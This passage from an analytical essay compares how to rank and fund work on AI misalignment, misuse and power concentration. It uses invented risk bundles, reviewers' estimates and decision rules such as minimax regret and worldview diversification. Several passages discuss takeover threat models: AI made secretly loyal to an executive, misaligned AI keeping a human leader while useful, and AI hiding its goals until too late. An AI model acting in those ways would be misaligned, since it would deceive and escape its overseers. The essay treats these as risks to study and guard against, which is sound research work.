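Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the main argument for this link. Their definition of "misuse" includes a group subjugating everyone else. Such a group needs AI that reliably carries out long plans, and it can't rely on a system with its own goals to do that. *The Alignment Trap* raises a similar worry, that safety measures meant to keep AI under human control could help a few people gain dangerous amounts of power. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* includes the link in its story, which assumes that developers solve alignment in time.

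But (1 − a) treats alignment as all or nothing, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it comes in degrees. An AI system might follow instructions well enough to allow one catastrophic act of misuse, yet not well enough to rule out a takeover by the AI itself, so both risks would be high. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish a system whose goals match its owner's today from one that keeps following the owner's goals as they change. A long conspiracy requires a system that keeps following those goals, while one that only matches them today may drift into misalignment. Someone could also reduce one risk without raising the other by aligning AI with the interests of everyone affected or by training it to resist misuse.

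Secret loyalty makes the formula even harder to apply. Forethought warns that a chief executive could order an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors. A single number for "alignment fails" can't cover this case, because alignment would have succeeded for the executive but failed for his board, his customers and the army that buys the system.

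There are also reasons to expect misalignment and power concentration to rise together. Forethought describes the threat models for AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups as pretty similar and recommends many of the same defences, including alignment audits, monitoring of AI activity and security against insiders who tamper with training. A commenter on its summary argued that attempting a coup with AI makes it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to supervise it when most would oppose the plot.

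Participants in the same discussion considered what a successful coup would imply about alignment. One thought that if AI systems took over a country and then handed power to the person who had instructed them, alignment would seem to be working. Another replied that misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place for as long as he was useful. A world that had failed to prevent a coup had probably also neglected basic alignment work, since security and audits protect against both coups and misalignment. These arguments point in opposite directions, and nobody in the discussion quantified either.

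### Shared causes and the direct link

Much of the argument that the two risks rise together is about shared causes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that competitive races raise both risks by encouraging reckless development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that actors who don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those who do, which may threaten catastrophe even if AI is aligned. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), executives may face unprecedented temptation to subvert their own AI systems during sudden jumps in capability, and the danger is greatest when capabilities advance faster than governance. This claim supports including both f and n in the formula for power concentration.

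*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives another reason to include n. Power can become concentrated while AI does exactly what its operators want, but concentration alone doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow. Someone who predicts one also has to explain why the available ways of correcting abuses of power would fail.

Current AI systems provide some evidence about how correction fails. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six AI systems in political regimes ranging from the United States to China. It found that regulation with gaps failed to deter misuse, and that human oversight did little when users didn't comply with it. Systems directed by executive authorities often escaped formal oversight, especially in security and military institutions, while fragmented systems left nobody clearly accountable. None of this required a fast takeoff,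 so some of the risk of power concentration probably doesn't depend on f.

A reader can accept both the shared causes and the direct link. The table shows four formulas for power concentration, all of which give 0.25 at the baseline. Misalignment averages 0.26 across the two bundles, and misuse is back at 0.22.

| Assumption about power concentration | Formula | Worried bundle | Unworried bundle | Average | Place |
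|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs aligned AI and a fast takeoff | (1 − a) × f | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Third |
| Also needs states to fail | 2 × (1 − a) × f × n | 0.256 | 0.064 | 0.16 | Third |
| Depends only on takeoff speed | 0.5 × f | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Second |
| Depends on takeoff speed and states, but not on alignment | f × n | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 | First |

Adding state failure doesn't change the average as long as (1 − a) is also in the formula. But if alignment has no effect on power concentration, the shared causes keep power concentration ahead of misuse, and in the bottom row they keep it first. So someone who wants to know whether bundles change the ranking should focus on how alignment affects power concentration. The baseline is the same in all four rows, so it doesn't show that this link matters.

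In the bottom row, the worried bundle's probabilities for misalignment and power concentration add up to more than 1. That is possible only if both can happen, as when a group seizes power and later loses it to its own AI. The analyst must then decide which risk to count that outcome under, or she will count it twice.

### An omitted bundle

Power concentration is most likely when alignment is easy and takeoff is fast. Testing one worried bundle and one unworried bundle leaves out that combination. The AI Futures Project's story about a chief executive describes such a future, with a takeoff speed borrowed from *AI 2027*.

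Suppose the funder adds a third bundle with a = 0.2, f = 0.8 and n = 0.8. It gives misalignment 0.128, misuse 0.22 and power concentration 0.64. With equal weight on the three bundles, the averages are 0.216 for misalignment, 0.22 for misuse and 0.32 for power concentration. This restores the baseline order, though misalignment is only just behind misuse. Power concentration comes first once the new bundle has only about 16% of the weight, if the rest is split evenly between the original bundles.

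A rank reversal found with two bundles is therefore weak evidence, because adding one plausible bundle can undo it. The ranking also depends on the sign of the correlation. Suppose slow takeoff goes with hard alignment, as in Lifland's pattern, and states fail when takeoff is fast. The averages are then 0.08 for misalignment, 0.22 for misuse and 0.34 for power concentration, and correlation makes the baseline order more secure.

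### A test with real people's estimates

Part of this comparison can use real numbers from Carlsmith and his nine reviewers. Multiplying a person's probabilities for the first five premises gives their probability that AI disempowers nearly all of humanity. The product of the first two can stand in for the chance that someone builds the AI. Subtracting the disempowerment probability from that chance leaves the chance that advanced AI exists and humans keep control of it, in which case somebody could use it to rule.

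Members of the AI Futures Project guessed that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator. The table applies 10% and 20% to the reviewers' answers.

| | Multiplying the group's averages | Averaging each person's own products |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| Advanced AI without an AI takeover | 36.0% | 29.7% |
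| Dictatorship by a chief executive, at 20% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Dictatorship by a chief executive, at 10% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

Keeping people's answers together raises the estimated risk of an AI takeover and lowers that of a dictatorship, as in the invented example. This reverses their order if the chance of a dictatorship is 20%, but at 10% the AI takeover comes first with either method. The order changes only if that chance is between about 18% and 38%, so the two methods agree for most of the AI Futures Project's range.

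This is a rough test. The guesses cover only a chief executive acting alone, and the team expects a higher figure if a small group could also seize power. The probabilities for AI takeover come from ten people chosen by one funder. Kokotajlo and Lifland have by far the highest totals among them, and both belong to the AI Futures Project, so the two sets of numbers aren't independent.

Some of the negative link here is just arithmetic. Suppose two people both give a dictatorship a 10% chance if there is no AI takeover. If one of them gives an AI takeover a 70% chance, that person's overall chance of a dictatorship is 3%. If the other gives an AI takeover a 10% chance, the overall figure is 9%. They agree about how tempting and feasible a coup would be, and differ only on how likely humans are to still be in a position to stage one.

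A funder must also consider how bad each outcome would be. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that people willing to seize power are more likely than average to be callous or manipulative, and may be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for AI. On the other hand, an AI takeover would suggest that alignment techniques had completely failed. In the invented example with two bundles, misalignment no longer ranks first if power concentration is more than about 1.6 times as bad. The funder's view of that ratio could easily matter more than the correlation.

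### Governance strategies across two uncertainties

A study of governance strategies applies a similar kind of test to real policy options. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, asked which of three strategies looks best as alignment difficulty and the time until transformative AI vary together. By transformative AI they mean systems that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The strategies are:

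- cooperative development, in which national and international rules give trustworthy developers a lead, and several of them build aligned AI for defence
- strategic advantage, in which the United States or a coalition of allies takes control of its AI companies, or something close to it, and races to build aligned AI first
- a global moratorium, in which countries jointly stop development above a certain level of capability

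Their scale of alignment difficulty runs from 1 to 10. Current training methods are enough at levels 1 to 3, methods that are still experimental are enough at levels 4 to 7, and levels 8 to 10 require fundamentally new approaches or have no solution. Their written results give roughly this picture:

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
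| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with more sophisticated rules, though the case for strategic advantage extends into this range at levels 5 and 6 | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative development, in the hope of a breakthrough |

Changing one factor at a time can miss a strategy here, depending on the analyst's baseline. Suppose she starts by assuming easy alignment and a timeline of more than 20 years, which favours cooperative development. If only the timeline falls, to about four years, strategic advantage comes first. If only alignment becomes very hard, cooperative development stays first. If both change, a moratorium comes first, although it did not in either separate test. But if she starts from moderate difficulty and 5 to 20 years, making alignment very hard is enough to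 put the moratorium first.

Each cell is also partly a bundle already. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that takeoff speed and the balance between attack and defence both correlate with their axes. Longer timelines generally imply a slower takeoff. Harder alignment generally favours attack, because reliable defensive AI is harder to build. Shorter timelines also generally favour attack, because a single attacker can use a new weapon as soon as it works, while a whole society has to adopt the defences. Moving from one cell to the next therefore also changes the assumptions about one or both of these factors. A reader who expects a slow takeoff within five years, for example, won't find her view in the table.

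Their results for easy alignment and short timelines show the conflict between risks. They favour strategic advantage in this case because AI could spread to malicious actors quickly, and a single strong project could limit misuse. But in the invented example, power concentration has its highest value, 0.64, under a similar combination. They do treat centralisation as a serious drawback, since the project would be a single point of failure and somebody could corrupt it. A funder more worried about coups than about misuse could accept their whole description of this case and still choose a different strategy.

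The study compares strategies and doesn't rank misalignment, misuse and power concentration, so it can't settle which of those risks comes first. It also gives no probabilities for the cells. Martin and colleagues assume a reader who is otherwise indifferent between the strategies, though they call this assumption unrealistic. They treat all three strategies as feasible in principle, but think a moratorium would be the hardest to bring about.

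One reader objected that nobody knows which cell we are in. The reader argued that even a modest chance of hard alignment should favour a moratorium, because misalignment would be so much worse than an unnecessary delay. As an invented example, suppose cooperative development leads to a loss of 0 if alignment is easy and 100 if it is hard, while a successful moratorium leads to a loss of 10 either way. The moratorium then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of hard alignment is above 10%, even though cooperative development is better in the most likely cell.

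The reply was that a moratorium might fail, in which case careful developers would have given up their lead and nobody would have built defences against dangerous AI. If a failed moratorium means a loss of 30 when alignment is easy and 100 when it is hard, and half of all moratoriums fail, then trying one is justified only if the chance that alignment is hard is above about 31%. The reply included the concession that assigning probabilities to the cells would probably favour a moratorium more than the study's results do.

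Correlation affects this threshold too. Martin and colleagues suggest that clear evidence of danger would make a moratorium easier to agree on, and such evidence seems more likely if alignment is hard. If a moratorium succeeds 80% of the time when alignment is hard and 50% of the time when it is easy, the threshold falls from 31% to about 22%. But if hard alignment mostly means AI systems that hide their goals until it is too late, countries may get less warning than they would if alignment were easy, which would raise the threshold.

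## How should one choose when the bundles disagree?

A funder who tests whole bundles may find that a different risk ranks first in each. In the invented example with three risks, misuse is 0.22 and power concentration is 0.16 in both bundles, but misalignment is 0.512 in the worried bundle and 0.008 in the unworried one. Misalignment therefore ranks first in the worried bundle, and misuse ranks first in the unworried one. The funder has only one budget, so she needs a rule for deciding how to spend it when the rankings differ.

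To compare the rules, assume that a unit of effort removes a tenth of the risk it targets and affects nothing else.

| One unit of effort on | Risk removed if the worried bundle is right | Risk removed if the unworried bundle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.0512 | 0.0008 |
| Misuse | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Power concentration | 0.016 | 0.016 |

### Weighted expected value

The most familiar rule is to multiply each result by the funder's trust in that bundle and add the products. With equal trust, effort on misalignment removes 0.5 × 0.0512 + 0.5 × 0.0008 = 0.026. The figures for misuse and power concentration are 0.022 and 0.016, so she chooses misalignment.

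This rule needs a weight for every bundle, and a small change in one weight can redirect all the spending. The whole budget goes to misuse if the worried bundle's weight falls below the 42% threshold from the previous section.

The assumption about effort matters at least as much. People in the worried bundle think alignment is hard, so they may also think that a unit of effort achieves less. If a unit removes less than about 4.3% of the misalignment risk, instead of the assumed 10%, misuse is the better target in both bundles. It makes sense to check this assumption before arguing about weights.

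### Minimax regret

Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one. It needs no weights on the bundles. If the worried bundle is right, misalignment was the best choice, and choosing misuse falls short by 0.0512 − 0.022 = 0.0292. If the unworried bundle is right, misuse was the best choice, and choosing misalignment falls short by 0.022 − 0.0008 = 0.0212. The rule therefore picks misalignment.

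| Choice | Regret if worried is right | Regret if unworried is right | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0 | 0.0212 | 0.021 |
| Misuse | 0.0292 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Power concentration | 0.0352 | 0.006 | 0.035 |

Misalignment ranks first again. But under this rule it would still rank first for someone who put only 5% credence in the worried bundle, even though misuse would then have nearly seven times the expected value of misalignment.

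She can do better by splitting her effort, assuming half a unit achieves half as much. If a share s goes to misalignment and the rest to misuse, her regret is (1 − s) × 0.0292 if the worried bundle is right and s × 0.0212 if the unworried one is. The first falls as s rises and the second grows, so the worst regret is smallest where they are equal:

s = 0.0292 / (0.0292 + 0.0212) ≈ 58%

Putting 58% on misalignment and 42% on misuse reduces the worst regret to about 0.012, a little over half of what it was. It also lowers the expected value from 0.026 to 0.0243, which seems a modest loss.

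That split depends on measuring regret in absolute terms. It achieves 76% of the best possible result if the worried bundle is right, but only 44% if the unworried one is. Someone who wanted to treat the two bundles alike could instead equalise these percentages by giving misalignment only 37%, which would achieve about 64% of the best possible result whichever bundle is right.

Minimax regret is also very sensitive to which bundles are on the list. The third bundle from the previous section, with easy alignment, fast takeoff and failing states, put power concentration at 0.64. Adding it raises the worst regret to 0.051 for misalignment and 0.042 for misuse, while power concentration stays at 0.035 and moves from last place to first. Under expected value, power concentration ranked first only once the new bundle had about 16% of the weight. Minimax regret ignores weights, so including the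 bundle is enough, and whoever writes the list strongly influences the result.

### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, uses a kind of splitting for much broader choices. Karnofsky, one of its founders, described the practice in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) as putting significant resources behind each worldview that the organisation found highly plausible. He used "worldview" to mean a mixture of beliefs about facts, values and method that favours a certain kind of giving.

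In its current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It generally divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one overall, without converting their results into a shared metric. It acknowledges that this will not maximise impact by any single standard, and does not claim to have a precise formula for the shares.

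Suppose the funder puts 20% trust in the worried bundle. If the funder averages the two bundles, misuse comes out ahead and misalignment gets nothing. With separate budgets, 20% of the money goes to misalignment, the top priority in that bundle, whatever the average is. A small change in trust then moves only a small amount of money. Power concentration still gets nothing, because it isn't the top priority in either bundle.

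Karnofsky's case for diversification relied on two conditions: strong uncertainty about which worldview is right, and strongly diminishing returns to funding any one of them. He guessed roughly that, for causes like AI risk, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, putting everything into it achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14. Concentrating the money does more good once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. He also thought diversification made no sense for someone giving $100,000 a year.

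This argument is about expected value. If Karnofsky's guess held at every scale, a funder who maximised expected value in the three-risk example would give about 44% to misalignment, 34% to misuse and 22% to power concentration, without needing separate budgets.

In his second argument, Karnofsky imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know who will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money should give some of it to the others' causes. On his numbers, the rich person's own cause would lose only about half of what it could have gained, while the others would be far better off.

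Coefficient Giving puts most weight on a related point, that there may be no common scale for comparing, say, animal suffering with human suffering, though it calls this position controversial. This argument is weaker for a choice among AI risks, which all seem to belong to the global catastrophic risk worldview. The worried and unworried bundles differ mainly about probabilities, and a funder can measure success under either one as a lower chance of catastrophe. People also disagree about method, such as how far to trust long theoretical arguments, and a funder might reasonably doubt that one calculation can be fair to both sides of that dispute. Even so, the case for averaging is much stronger here than it is for comparing animal and human suffering.

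### Gains that separate budgets miss

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects that fixed budgets imply inconsistent values from year to year. An invented example shows why this wastes money. In the first year, an extra $1 million would buy 10 units of progress on misalignment or 2 on misuse. In the second year, good alignment projects are scarce, and $1 million would buy 5 units on misalignment or 3 on misuse. If $1 million moves from the misuse budget to the misalignment budget in the first year and back in the second, progress on misalignment rises by 10 − 5 = 5 units and progress on misuse by 3 − 2 = 1. Both worldviews are better off by their own standards, and nobody has to decide how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other.

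Part of the problem is having to spend the same amount every year, which would hurt even a funder with one worldview. But borrowing between worldviews is risky too, because if the people in charge of the AI budget become more alarmed each year, they may keep borrowing and never reach the calm year in which they promised to repay.

In its January 2018 update on choosing causes, which Sempere quotes, Open Philanthropy planned to give each bucket of money its own standards for grants. It was also drawn to the idea that one worldview should give up a modest, ordinary amount of good when another could achieve a huge and unusual amount. Sempere found this inelegant and would rather estimate relative values directly. He suspected that bargaining would produce exchange rates that depended on who negotiated harder. He also conceded that estimates for speculative long-term causes were very rudimentary,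 which is the difficulty that separate buckets were meant to avoid.

Giving each worldview its own budget can also fund projects that undo each other. One budget might go to a campaign for a global moratorium on advanced AI while the other goes to a coalition trying to build it first. If the two efforts cancel out, the money would have been better spent, by the standards of both worldviews, on something else, even something that is not a high priority under either.

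The three-risk example contains a less obvious conflict, because its formula raises the risk of power concentration when alignment succeeds. Suppose research lowers the probability that alignment fails by a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.72 in the worried bundle. Misalignment falls by 0.051, but power concentration rises by 0.064, from 0.16 to 0.224, so the research makes the total worse on that formula. The formula is disputed, but none of the rules can correct for a side effect the analyst leaves out of the table.

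Giving each worldview a separate budget can also miss a good compromise. Suppose a project removes 0.040 of risk if the worried bundle is right and 0.020 if the unworried one is. It isn't the best project under either worldview, so neither budget would fund it. Splitting the money equally between each worldview's best project would remove 0.037 if the worried bundle is right and 0.011 if the unworried one is, so the compromise removes more in both cases. A funder using expected value or minimax regret would choose it.

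### Doing tolerably well in many futures

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, starts from a proposed plan instead of a set of probabilities. Analysts use scenario discovery, described earlier, to find the futures in which the plan does badly, then change the plan and test it again. They aim for a plan that does tolerably well across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

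The three-risk example shows how this works on a small scale. A plan counts as tolerable if, in each future, it removes at least half as much risk as the best plan for that future. Spending everything on misalignment fails badly, because it achieves only 4% of the best result if the unworried bundle is right. Spending everything on misuse fails narrowly, because it achieves 43% if the worried bundle is right. An even split between the two passes, with 71% if the worried bundle is right and 52% if the unworried one is.

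The analyst then tries the third bundle, in which power concentration is large, and the even split achieves only 27%. She revises the plan to give each risk a third of the effort. The new plan achieves 58% in the worried bundle, 59% in the unworried one and 51% in the third.

The method replaced one judgement with others, because someone has to choose the standard and decide which futures to include. The 58/42 split that minimised regret would have failed the first test with 44%, but it would have passed if the standard had been 40%. The choice of futures matters too, since any plan will fail in a sufficiently strange one. Probabilities usually come back near the end, once the analyst knows where a plan fails. The funder can then ask how likely that future would have to be for a different plan to be worth its cost, which is often easier than giving a probability to every future at the start.

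### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two more numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

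Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have one. If you guess that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance about the die rather than the randomness of the roll.

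Most uncertainty about AI catastrophe is of the first kind. One of Lohn's examples is a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. The study measures how the models behave in simulations, but nobody knows how far people in a real crisis would defer to them.

An expert can express all this as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn gets a probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two. The concerned group's 25% in the 2023 project could therefore mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), with no ignorance, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), with almost total ignorance. The sceptics and the concerned could even have the same certainty of catastrophe, 0.0005, despite probabilities 250 times apart, and disagree about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. This is only a possibility,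 because nobody asked them for the three numbers.

The conversion needs care because it can change which risk ranks first. Suppose our funder describes misalignment as (0.008, 0.488, 0.504), which gives a belief of 0.008 and a plausibility of 0.512, the same as her two bundles. Lohn's formula turns this into a probability of 1.6%, whereas averaging the bundles gave 26%. Misalignment leads at 26% but falls far behind misuse at 1.6%.

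Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If they are undecided about the rest, their combined belief is 32% and plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, one standard rule puts both belief and plausibility at 4.2%, while another puts belief at 3% and plausibility at 32%. These rules also treat the experts as independent, which is doubtful when they have read the same few authors. Lohn offers a different method for people who are judging the same evidence, and admits that having several rules with such varied results is an important shortcoming.

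The funder still has to choose when the estimate is a range. Misalignment's range of 0.008 to 0.512 includes misuse's 0.22, so she must decide how much weight to give the top of the range. Misalignment comes first if that weight is above 42%, the same threshold as before, though the weight now reflects her attitude to ignorance instead of her trust in a worldview. Lohn's practical recommendation is more modest and easier to accept. It is to keep asking experts for probabilities and also ask them how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. From the answers, a funder could tell whether the experts disagree about the evidence or all have little of it.

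### Policies that both sides can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, go further and argue that probabilities of existential catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They think governments should prefer measures that are compatible with a wide range of estimates and worth having even if the risk is negligible. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, and better evidence about how people use AI. They later wrote a statement with members of the *AI 2027* team that both sides could sign without conceding their main dispute. It endorses transparency, auditing and reporting, and calls on governments to build the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing.

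The three-risk example shows why this can work. In the version where misuse also requires states to fail, and both bundles agree about weapons, the risk of misuse is 0.352 in the worried bundle and 0.088 in the unworried one. A programme that lowered the chance of state failure by a tenth would cut both misalignment and misuse risk by a tenth. The combined reduction would be 0.086 in the worried bundle and 0.010 in the unworried one. In both bundles, that is more than a programme would achieve by cutting only one of the risks by a tenth. The funder could therefore choose the broader programme without assigning weights to the bundles, provided it cost no more than the narrower ones.

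The worried side can object that, if it is right, such policies are too weak. Under the worried bundle, the risk from misalignment is still 46% after the programme. Few people who believed that figure would consider audits and better-informed officials enough.

Suppose a strict policy would halve the risk from misalignment, but with side effects as bad as adding 0.05 to the risk of catastrophe. Its net benefit is 0.206 if the worried bundle is right and −0.046 if the unworried one is. A rule that policies must be acceptable in both bundles would reject it, but expected value favours it over the programme to strengthen states whenever the worried bundle has more than about 32% of the weight. The rule effectively gives the unworried side a veto, however little weight the funder gives it.

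Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the harm from drastic measures is large and easy to underestimate. Restricting advanced AI to a few developers could concentrate power and leave society with fewer defenders. If the side effects were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the strict policy would need about 89% of the weight. So part of the argument is about the harm from acting, which people can study without agreeing on how likely AI is to escape control.

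As a middle course, a government can adopt the measures everyone accepts and prepare stricter ones to use if specified warning signs appear. This suits people who expect such signs before a catastrophe, but those who expect AI systems to behave well until it is too late will still think it does too little.

### What each rule asks of the analyst

| Rule | What the analyst must supply | When it departs from expected value |
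|---|---|---|
| Weighted expected value | A weight for each bundle and a common unit of harm | |
| Minimax regret | A complete list of bundles and options, and a common unit | When the bundle with the most at stake has little weight |
| Separate budgets | A share of money for each worldview, and each worldview's own ranking | When returns hardly diminish, or when a compromise project beats both favourites |
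| Robust decision making | A model, a wide set of futures and a standard for "tolerable" | When the option with the best average does very badly in some future |
| Belief and plausibility | Evidence for and against, a rule for combining experts and an attitude to ignorance | When the funder weights ignorance differently from her trust in the bundles |
| Policies acceptable to both sides | What each side would accept | When a costly measure would help greatly in one bundle and do harm in another |

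For a funder choosing among AI risks, expected value is a sensible starting point because the bundles' estimates share a unit. If every weight she considers reasonable gives the same answer, the other rules add little. If those weights run from 30% to 60%, they fall on both sides of the 42% threshold, and splitting the money limits her losses from a wrong choice while giving up little expected value.

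Governments can't always split their response the way a foundation can when it gives 58% of its budget to misalignment. A country either joins a moratorium or stays out. Countries can agree on a weaker or shorter treaty, but one that is half as strict or half as long may achieve much less than half the benefit if a country outside it can build the system its members have agreed not to build.
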